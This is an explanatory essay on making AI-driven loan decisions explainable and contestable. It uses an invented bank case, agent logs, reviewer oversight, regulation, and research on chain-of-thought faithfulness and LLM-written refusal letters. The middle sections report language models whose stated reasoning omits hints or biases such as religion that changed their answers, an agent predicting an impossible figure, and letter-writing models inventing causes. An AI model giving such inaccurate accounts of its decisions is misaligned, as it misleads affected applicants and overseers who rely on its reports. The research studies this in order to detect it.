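The same fault can change the decision for one applicant but not for another. The missing account received €700 a month. If it had received €500, the tool would have returned €2,100, the ratio would have been 33.3%, and the applicant would have got the loan without learning of the error. A bank that finds such a fault should therefore look for other refused applicants who had an account the tool didn't read.

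### The figure and its source

"Insufficient income" would be an accurate reason for the refusal, but it would hide the mistake. If the bank added the €1,900 figure, the applicant might still think it excludes certain kinds of pay. "We found €1,900 a month in payments into two accounts, ending 204 and 881" lets the applicant name the missing account in their first phone call.

Naming what the tool left out can help as much as naming what it counted. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response to a consultation by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, gives an invented example. Mei Lau earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a regular services contract, and the loan requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. The bank's AI agent misclassifies the contract payments as transfers between her own accounts and excludes them. The refusal notice names the excluded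 category, so she can explain what the payments are, and a reviewer can correct the classification from her bank statements and contract without examining the inside of a model. Contestability has not tried the notice on real customers.

Records of tool calls also help in checking an explanation that mentions a tool. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explaining automated business processes, gives the example of an agent that scores suppliers from 0 to 10. Price counts for 30% of the total, delivery time and compliance for 25% each, and reputation for 20%. One supplier scores 5, 4, 3 and 4 on these criteria, for a total of 4.05, below the pass mark of 5.

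The agent's explanation lists "causal-inference" among the techniques it used and predicts that fixing compliance would raise the total to 6.3. Under the agent's own weights, raising compliance from 3 to a perfect 10 would add only 25% of 7, or 1.75, for a total of 5.8. The supplier would still pass, but no correct calculation could give 6.3. A record of the tool calls would show whether the agent ran a calculation at all. Fettke and colleagues include the example to show a format, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

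### Agents that choose their own steps

The loan pipeline has so far followed a fixed order. An agent can instead decide what to do next after each answer, so an applicant has more to ask about. Fettke and colleagues list questions such as why a process took a particular path, or why it passed a case to a more senior team.

The order of the agent's steps can change the result. If the agent reads the exception for people with ten years at the same employer before it calculates the ratio, it may look up how long the applicant has worked for their employer. If it first calculates the ratio as 36.8% and finds the 35% limit, it may recommend refusal and stop searching.

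An early step can also affect a much later one without a visible link. Zhu and colleagues describe systems in which one agent plans the work, stores intermediate results in a shared memory, and has another agent call the tools. If an agent writes "income verified" into that memory at step 3, an agent at step 30 may rely on it without seeing the figure or the accounts.

Replays are also harder when an agent chooses which tools to call. A fixed pipeline runs a corrected income through the same steps as before, but an agent given a different income may call a tool it didn't call in the original case. The decision record will have no stored answer for that call, so the bank has to supply one and disclose that it did.

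Logging everything does not solve the problem, because the full log is too long for anyone to read. Many agents send the whole history back to the language model at every step. If each of 40 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model receives 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 tokens in total, or roughly 600,000 words. Only 40,000 of those tokens are new. Storing only what each step added removes 95% of the text and loses nothing, provided the log also records where the software cut or summarised the history. The remaining text, roughly 30,000 words, is still far too long for an applicant or a reviewer to read.

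### Shortening the log

Suppose, in a variant of the loan case, an agent planned its own work and left this log.

| Step | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the application: income €2,600, repayments €700, three accounts |
| 2 | Called the income tool for three accounts: timed out |
| 3 | Sent the same request: timed out |
| 4 | Drafted a request to the applicant for payslips |
| 5 | Called the income tool for two accounts: €1,900 |
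| 6 | Deleted the draft |
| 7 | Called the credit model: 0.18 |
| 8 | Looked up the applicant's postal address |
| 9 | Searched the policy: clause 7.3 |
| 10 | Divided €700 by €1,900: 36.8% |
| 11 | Recommended refusal |
| 12 | Reviewer confirmed |

Four rules could shorten it:

1. Trace back from the decision and keep every step that supplied something a later step used, including anything read from memory.
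2. Merge identical retries into one line with a count, but keep any retry that changed the request.
3. Keep abandoned work if finishing it might have changed the outcome.
4. Replay the case without each remaining entry, apart from the decision itself. If the outcome stays the same, drop the entry and leave it out of the later replays as well.

To apply the fourth rule, the bank needs a stand-in for each entry, as in the but-for test. The natural stand-in for a failed call is a successful answer, and for abandoned work, the finished work. If the tool had answered the request for three accounts, the agent would have seen an income of €2,600 and recommended approval. If the agent had sent its draft, the payslips would have shown the same income, so the bank keeps both entries. Without the credit score, the agent would still have recommended refusal, so the bank drops that entry.

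The next table compares the result with three simpler ways to shorten the same log.

| Method | Entries left | What a reader could not find out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five steps | 5 | Where the €1,900 came from |
| Drop errors and abandoned work | 8 | That the agent had asked for a third account and failed |
| Trace the data back, with the score among the agent's inputs | 7 | The same, and that it nearly asked for payslips |
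| Apply all four rules | 8 | Nothing that changed the outcome |

Dropping the errors and applying all four rules both leave eight entries, but only applying the rules preserves the reason the account is missing. Tracing the data back fails here because the call that timed out returned no data, even though it changed what the agent asked for next.

Leaving dropped entries out of later replays matters when a log contains duplicates, such as two searches that both found clause 7.3. If the bank tested each search separately, both would look unnecessary, as with two copies of a clause. If it leaves out the first search while testing the second, the recommendation changes and the bank keeps the second search. Programmers use much the same method to shrink inputs that crash a program.

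This single log was invented to include the kinds of step that summaries tend to lose, so it cannot show how often the rules would work on real logs. The rules also cannot reveal a missing step, because they only select from steps that happened. If the agent had never asked about the third account, the log would have no entry about it. The bank would need a separate list of required checks, such as comparing declared with verified income, and a line in the summary for each check the agent skipped.

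The replays take the most computing. Rules 1 to 3 leave nine entries, and testing each one except the decision 50 times takes 400 runs. A bank would probably run the replays for disputed cases and apply only the first three rules to the rest.

### Asking a language model to find the faulty step

Another option, which takes less work, is to give the log to a language model and ask which step went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), using logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. People had labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

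The researchers tried showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the error. At best, the methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. They identified the decisive step in 14.2% of cases at best, and some did worse than random guessing. Showing the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, and showing one step at a time worked better for finding the step.

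Later in 2025, West and colleagues improved on this in *Abduct, Act, Predict* by asking a model to suggest a hidden cause, propose a small correction and predict what would have happened next. The method found the decisive step in about 47% of logs from automatically generated systems and 29% of logs from hand-built systems. Models have become much stronger since, so neither set of figures is a good guide to what the best ones could do at the end of 2026.

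Even with a much better score, the bank could not send out the model's answer as an explanation, because the model predicts the effect of a correction without making it. The model can quickly identify steps that may be at fault, and the bank can then test each one by replaying the case with that step corrected.

Lending poses a further difficulty because these tests start from tasks known to have failed. The loan log ends with a completed recommendation and a confirmed decision. Nothing in it marks the case as a failure, and the applicant may be the only person who can tell that it was one.

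### The reviewer as a component

To explain the reviewer's part, the bank needs to establish what the reviewer saw, what they could change and what they did change.

| Question | Answer in the loan case | Where the bank can find it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewer see? | The recommendation, the 36.8% ratio and the 35% limit | A copy of the screen as it appeared |
| What could they change? | They could approve the loan or send the file back | The software's permissions and the bank's staff rules |
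| What did they change? | Nothing, after six seconds | The times and edits in the decision record |

The reviewer's screen may not show everything in the file. The declared income of €2,600 was in the file, but if the screen showed only the ratio and the limit, the reviewer had no reason to suspect an error. Permissions can also be misleading. Software may offer an "approve" button that staff can use only after writing a report to a manager, while confirming a refusal takes one click.

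The reviewer's part also depends on choices that can't be explained from any log of the case. Fettke and colleagues include questions such as why a process may bypass manual review, or why help is requested only after three attempts. Someone at the bank decided how many files a reviewer must clear in an hour, and an honest account of a six-second review would include that number.

### Deference to automated advice

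Experiments have long found that people miss errors when a usually reliable computer fails to flag them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

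The students were not professionals and risked nothing by being wrong. Evidence from a public office is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a risk score that helps them decide whether to investigate. For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

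The call staff did not know about the fault, but they had other information, including what the caller told them. The bank's reviewer had only a ratio and a limit, and so could not have discovered the missing account even with good judgment. The information a reviewer has may matter as much as their willingness to disagree.

People may also defer to advice whether or not it comes from a computer. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people in the Netherlands the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. They did not find that people followed the advice more when it was attributed to the algorithm. If people do defer to advice in general, a reviewer might be just as likely to confirm a recommendation from a junior employee as the same recommendation from a language model.

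Banks often count how many recommendations their reviewers override, but this count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewers override 50. If all 50 were wrong, the reviewers caught half the errors. If they overrode right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, they corrected five errors and introduced 45, so the bank would have made fewer errors without them.

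To tell these apart, the bank can slip files with known errors into the reviewers' work and see how many they catch. It should include errors that its tools really make, such as a missing account, and stop the test files before they reach a customer. If a reviewer misses the error in all 50 such files, the review, as the bank has set it up, offers applicants little protection from that error. The bank should then change what the reviewer sees before blaming the reviewer.

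### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions.

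*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority treated the deactivations as automated decisions because no human intervened. CNIL worked with the Dutch authority on the case. The decisions significantly affected the drivers because they could not earn money through a blocked account.

Uber disputes the facts. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge a suspension, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

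The disagreement shows why each case needs its own record of review. A policy of human review is weak evidence that anyone reviewed a particular driver's account before the software blocked it. A record with the reviewer's name, the time and a copy of the screen they saw would be much stronger evidence. A review that happens only after a driver complains is too late to make the original decision a human one.

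The ruling does not settle how much review is enough, since the authority found none. The invented bank's reviewer spent six seconds on the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the EU data protection authorities' guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The bank's reviewer would meet the authority requirement but probably not the data requirement.

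In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of reasoning to Uber, ruling in a separate case brought by drivers that human involvement in some deactivations had been little more than symbolic. UK law is now different. Rijo notes that since February 2026 it has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records.

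### A banking supervisor's view

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has taken up the same problem before any large dispute has arisen. 卢 (2026) reports in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* that more than 60% of the projects in the second round of the HKMA's generative AI testing programme explored agents. In October 2026 the HKMA published a framework for responsible AI use, based on accountability, resilience and trust.

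Its *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector* sets out preliminary views and creates no new duties. According to Contestability, the paper proposes that banks tell customers when the bank is using agents, offer human help and review, keep meaningful human oversight, and make an agent's actions traceable. Banks welcomed the paper, although smaller ones may struggle to govern their models (Lai, 2026, in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*).

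The HKMA has been firmer about who is responsible. Its head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, said it will never accept a bank's excuse that the machine caused problems found in the bank's internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). By that standard, the invented bank would have to explain to the applicant why it relied on an income tool that could miss an account without warning, rather than blame the tool.

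The HKMA is also working with the Bank for International Settlements, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Saudi Arabia's central bank on a toolkit for judging whether particular uses of AI are reliable. It hopes to release the toolkit in early 2027, according to 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026).

Contestability's response to the discussion paper asks the HKMA to go further on what a reviewer must be able to do. In another version of Mei Lau's case, the agent makes no mistake. The bank's rules exclude income from any contract the client can end with less than 90 days' notice, and her client can end hers with 30. She accepts that but asks why the contract should count as zero when she has received three regular payments under it.

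The reviewer can confirm the calculation but has no document explaining the rule. He asks the department that wrote the rule and does not present a plausible guess as the bank's reason. The refusal stands, and the bank records her objection as unanswered. Contestability recommends recording the state of the objection, the original reason and the loan decision separately, so that a bank cannot close a complaint about a rule just by rechecking the arithmetic.

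## Reasons written by a language model

The language model that recommended refusing the loan can also write its reasons in clear sentences, at almost no cost. A bank with thousands of refusals to explain may want to send applicants those reasons, or have another model turn the decision record into a letter. The table distinguishes three texts that an applicant could receive.

| Text | Link to the decision | How to test the link |
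|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model writes before its recommendation | It can change the recommendation, because the model reads it while writing the rest | Cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the recommendation changes |
| Justification the bank requests afterwards | It had no effect on the decision, though it comes from the same model and file | Change the fact it calls decisive and run the case again |
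| Letter that a second model writes | It depends on the record or attribution that the second model receives | Compare each statement with the record |

Researchers call the reasoning a language model writes before its answer a chain of thought. The model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so writing "€700 is 36.8% of €1,900" can lead it to write "refuse". But the application file is also in the prompt, and a detail there can affect the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning.

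A justification written after a decision cannot have affected it. If the applicant complains in October and the bank asks the model why it recommended refusal in May, the model's only information about the May run is the text the bank gives it. It produces a likely reason from papers that anyone at the bank could read. Reasons also come too late to affect the decision when a model writes "refuse" before them in a single response, so the decision record should show which came first.

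### Hints that change the answer

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by asking it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and complete reasoning would mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They arranged answers in a pattern or attributed one to an authority, and these features regularly swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended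 to be longer, so a long, detailed account may be incomplete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on the grading. In a companion paper, Young (2026) had three automated graders judge the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, and the highest and lowest overall rates differed by 12.9 percentage points.

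The answer a customer sees can be less complete than the reasoning behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with that hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers. These figures are rough because the search words included common ones such as "source" and "pattern". Still, a bank that keeps only the answer will probably lose information about what influenced it.

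In a pipeline, much of the information that influences a model comes from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as their political views, placing the same text either in the user's message or in the answer to a tool call. Among answers that followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to record the decision to follow it when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary.

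A loan model would probably mention an income figure that it was instructed to use. The greater risk is that it leaves out a detail that affected the decision but that the bank never meant to count, such as a donation to a religious charity in the applicant's transactions.

### Unmentioned influences on loan and hiring decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such details in decisions about people. They had one model suggest factors that might matter, then created pairs of applications that differed mainly in one of them. They gave the pairs to seven models acting as loan officers, recruiters or university admissions staff. A factor counted as an unmentioned influence if it shifted the decisions and the models cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

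Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that application.

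Gemma 3 27B approved applications that suggested good English 4.8 points more often, and formally worded ones 4.4 points more often. The unmentioned effects of gender and ethnicity favoured women and minority applicants, though Arcuschin and colleagues caution that other differences between the altered applications may have affected the direction of these effects. The models date from 2025, so the effect sizes may not apply to current ones. An average shift of a few points also does not show whether the factor decided a particular case. The bank would have to remove the detail from that applicant's file and run the case again many times to find out.

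### Cutting or altering the reasoning

A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning leaves something out, but not whether what the model wrote affected its answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting Claude models' reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or rewording it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

A model's written reasoning can be tested for faithfulness by removing it and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning counts as after-the-fact. In one study using this test, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) argues that the test may partly measure ability, because a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning will give the same answer when that reasoning is removed.

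In the loan case, the bank could change "36.8%" to "33.3%" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. A switch to approval would show that the recommendation depended on that figure. If the model still recommended refusal, the bank would have to read the rest of the reasoning, because the model might have corrected the figure by redoing the division from the file.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines this test with a request for reasons. The experiment inserts a thought into a model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name, then checks whether the model leaves Einstein out and whether its explanation mentions the inserted thought. The inserted reasoning affected the outputs, but the models' explanations did not mention it. A justification requested afterwards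 can therefore be false even when the earlier reasoning shows the real cause. A bank that has stored the original reasoning should use that as evidence instead of asking the model again.

### Changing the fact that a model calls decisive

Justifications often name the facts that mattered most, and a bank can test such a claim by changing those facts. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind at the US bank BNY. The researchers invented 100 clients, each described by 18 facts such as age, assets and financial goals. Models chose one of 13 financial advisers for each client and named three facts as the most influential.

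The researchers then replaced one fact at a time with a very different value and counted how often the choice changed. They also kept one fact, hid the other 17 and counted how often the choice stayed the same. For two Claude models, replacing the fact named first changed the choice of adviser in about 62% of runs, compared with 32% for the fact named third. The order was therefore somewhat informative, but in more than a third of runs, replacing the supposedly most important fact did not change the choice.

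Across eight models and settings, the average correlation between the stated order and the measured effects was about 0.35 on both tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In about 58% of responses, a fact the model had not named scored higher than the weakest fact it had named. More reasoning reduced these omissions. On the test that kept one fact and hid the rest, GPT-5.4 omitted a stronger fact in 76% of responses without reasoning and 40% at its highest reasoning setting. Both tests examine one fact at a time, so they can miss facts that matter only in combination.

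Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, inferred what mattered to a model from its past choices. Models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four qualities, then named the quality that had mattered most. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. The models named the quality with the most weight in the formula 61% of the time. They almost never named an irrelevant quality, such as the thickness of a label's border, so their statements were far from random. Some mismatches may be due to the formula, which is only an approximation.

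Other researchers have compared stated reasons with Shapley values. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) had language models classify financial data and report whether each feature counted for or against the outcome, then calculated SHAP values for the same models. Some features that a model reported as positive had a strongly negative effect. Asking one model, Gemma-2-9B, for a rationale raised the average agreement between its reports and the SHAP values from 50.0% to 57.2%. The paper suggests that the models were guided by what a feature's name implies. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) proposes the same comparison as an audit for lenders and treats disagreement as a warning sign. Disagreement doesn't prove that the stated reason is wrong, because SHAP values depend on what replaces a missing feature. The bank can investigate by changing the disputed feature and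 running the model again.

### When written reasoning is informative

A language model's written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, suggests treating this reasoning as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan. If the model needs the scratchpad to solve a problem, the intermediate results written there probably influenced its answer.

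Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested this idea on 11 models. Some hints stated an answer, while others gave it as a calculation, such as the remainder after dividing a sum by four. Every model silently followed simple hints more often than it would have chosen the same answer by chance. The excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that followed them usually wrote out the working. Some models may have ignored these hints because they could not solve them. But in another experiment, models mostly showed their working even when they could have solved the hint without it.

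*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues against drawing strong conclusions from hint tests. With a larger computing budget, models mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings, so some omissions may result from tight limits on length. The paper also found that an unmentioned hint can act through the reasoning, for instance by changing which arguments the model writes down. Those arguments would then affect the answer, but the reader would not know why the model chose them. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to look for this effect by restarting the model many times from each of several points in its reasoning and seeing where the hinted answer becomes more likely.

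For a loan officer, the most useful reasoning is likely to be a long calculation, such as averaging twelve months of irregular income and deducting two existing loans. Anyone can check the arithmetic and see which figures went into it. In the example case, "€700 ÷ €1,900 = 36.8%" would let the bank spot the wrong income figure. But a capable model can do that division without writing it down, so the line alone doesn't prove that nothing else affected the recommendation. The bank can still use the line to decide what to change first in a replay.

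### Turning an attribution into a letter

A second model that writes the letter can introduce errors that were not in the decision or the attribution. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write letters for 400 people with unfavourable predictions. In the imagined decisions, they were refused credit, a promotion or a place at law school, or sent to remedial classes. Each prompt included the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the letters stated a feature's value, its direction (for or against the person) and its rank correctly.

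| Model that wrote the letter | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Even the best rate for direction would mean an error in about 40 of every 1,000 letters, if each letter explained three features and the errors were spread evenly.

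Most direction errors presented something in the person's favour as a reason against them. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters, apparently because more experience sounds better. The model made this mistake regardless of the person's sex, but women more often had one to five years of experience. As a result, only 37% of women received a letter with the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men.

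Some letters gave invented causes because the attribution contained no real ones. For a third of the students, the top three features all counted in their favour. Two models described these strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The same could happen with the loan applicant's passing score, because a model told to explain a refusal from that score has no true reason to give. GPT-4o mini also wrongly told employees with outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence.

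Including a person's sex, race, age or health in the letter-writing model's prompt caused other problems, even though the prediction had not used these facts. Among law applicants, 38% of non-white people but only 12% of white people received a letter from Claude Sonnet 4.6 stating that such characteristics had played no part. These statements took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not. Leaving these facts out removed most of these differences, but it also made GPT-4o mini invent values more often in the promotion letters. A bank would need to test its own model with and without these facts in the prompt.

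A language model may also add advice that nobody has checked. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an example of a chat with a refused borrower who earns $28,000. The system suggests that an income of around $50,000 might bring income's contribution to zero or above. The SHAP values in the example apply only to the borrower's current income, so the lender would have to run the credit model with an income of $50,000 to check the suggestion.

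### Letters that leave out a reason

A letter can state a true reason for a refusal and still mislead the person about what is preventing approval. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family refused US public housing because their assets are above the limit and they own a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced them and applied again would still be refused because of the home.

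Arunkumar V turned parts of seven rule systems into programs, including the rules for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty models then explained the programs' refusals. An explanation passed the main test if some change to the facts it named could reverse the refusal without changing what the person had asked for.

On refusals with several reasons, the smallest models passed 23% to 70% of the time, and the strongest, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92% to 99% of the time. The strongest models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. The cases were combinations of facts generated from the rules, so these rates do not measure how often real claimants receive such explanations.

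### Checking the letter against the record

Suppose a language model drafts a new letter from the bank's decision record. The table shows three faults that a check should catch.

| Sentence in the draft | What the record contains | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Your repayments would exceed 35% of your income." | The limit applies to verified income, here €1,900 | A lost condition |
| "Your short credit history also led to the refusal." | The score of 0.18 passed | An invented cause |
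| "If your income rises to €2,000, we will approve the loan." | No run with that income | Added advice |

The applicant earns €2,600, so the first sentence would be false without the word "verified". An income of €2,000 would meet the 35% limit, but the bank has not checked whether the rest of the pipeline would approve the loan at that income.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automated check for letters based on SHAP. One model extracts the rank, direction and value that a draft gives for each feature, and the system compares them with the original table. A critic then sends corrections to the writer. Ordinary software can do the critic's job, because it only has to look up the right entry. The bank's original letter about credit history could pass this check, so the bank also has to compare the draft with the component that caused the refusal.

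In Arunkumar V's tests, changing the prompt to ask for every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rates of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference on the three small models tested. Giving those models every reason, as calculated by the program that made the decision, raised their average pass rate to 95%. This was the most reliable method for them, and a bank can use it whenever it makes decisions using fixed rules.

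A second language model can review the draft, but how well it does so depends on the question it is asked. When three models were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, including many that would still have left the person refused after following them. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna told good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly, but one of the other two models was much less accurate.

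A bank that can rerun its pipeline can test the advice by making the suggested changes to the recorded case. When Arunkumar V asked the three small models what a person should change and applied their suggestions exactly as written, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

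## What would have changed the decision and what would show it was wrong

An applicant who knows why a bank refused a loan may ask what would have led to approval. The usual answer is a counterfactual explanation. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

### The nearest change that alters the outcome

Many different changes could reverse the same refusal. Most research therefore looks for the closest case with a different outcome, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). Wachter and colleagues express this search as a formula. If *x* is the person's case, *x*′ a changed version of it, *f* the model and *y*′ the score the person needs, the software solves

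min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ* (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The squared term measures how far the changed case's score is from the required score, and *d* measures how far the changed case is from the person's real case. The software repeats the search with larger values of *λ* until the score is close enough to the target. Otherwise, the search could return a tiny change that barely changes the score.

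The distance adds up the changes in all the features:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, so half of all applicants are within that distance of the median. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also favours answers that change only a few features.

The choice of scale can affect which advice the person gets. In the earlier lending model, *s* = 2*U* + *D*, an applicant who uses 80% of their credit and has missed one payment scores 2.6 and must lower this to 1.5 to pass. They could do so with credit use of 25%, or with credit use of 75% and no missed payment. If the MAD of credit use is 0.2, reducing credit use to 25% has a distance of 0.55 ÷ 0.2 = 2.75.

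The formula cannot measure the other change because it would have to divide by zero. The average applicant missed 0.2 payments, so at least 80% missed none and the MAD is 0. The lender has to choose another scale for missed payments. If it divides by 0.5, the change that includes the missed payment has a distance of 2.25 and is the nearest. If it divides by 0.25, the distance is 4.25 and the explanation leaves out the missed payment.

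### Searching the whole pipeline

In the loan case, searching the credit model alone for the smallest change that gives a passing score would not help the applicant. The score of 0.18 had already passed, so the search would return no change.

So the *f* in the formula has to be the whole pipeline, and the target has to be approval. Suppose the bank replays the case with four different changes and gets these results.

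| Change | Effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history ten years longer | Better score, ratio still 36.8% | Refuse |
| Verified income of €2,000 | Ratio of 35% | Approve |
| Repayments of €665 a month | Ratio of 35% | Approve, if the score still passes |
| Income tool reads the third account | Verified income of €2,600, ratio of 26.9% | Approve |

The condition in the third row matters because the applicant could meet the 35% rule by borrowing for longer, which would lower the repayments. The longer term might also raise the credit model's estimated probability of default above 0.20, and the applicant would then fail on the score.

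Wachter and colleagues used software that follows the slope of the model's score, which doesn't work for a pipeline that returns only "approve" or "refuse". The bank knows that €1,900 leads to refusal and €2,600 to approval, so it can instead test the midpoint and keep halving the range. Ten steps locate the turning point to within €1. If the bank tests each value 50 times because the language model's answers vary, the search takes 500 runs. This method assumes that there is only one turning point between the two figures.

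### Changes that people can make

A correct counterfactual can still be bad advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what has to be true for a counterfactual to be useful advice.

An explanation of what would have changed the decision usually assumes that a person can change one feature and keep the others as they are. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for each €1,000 of yearly income and two points for each year in their current job, and requires 40 points. Someone who earns €30,000 and has been in their job for four years has 38 points, so the lender tells them that an income of €32,000 would have been enough. They then move to a job that pays €34,000, but their years in the job go back to zero, which leaves them with 34 points. If they had stayed in their old job for six more months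 and got a €1,000 raise, they would have had the 40 points they needed.

The explanation did not mention length of employment, so the applicant had no reason to protect it. The invented bank's exception for people with ten years at the same employer could cause a similar problem. An applicant with nine years who changed jobs to earn more would lose the higher limit they would have qualified for a year later.

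Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, and that a change of career could undermine its advice. They note that a search can change several features at once, but the lender would still have to know which ones change together in real life.

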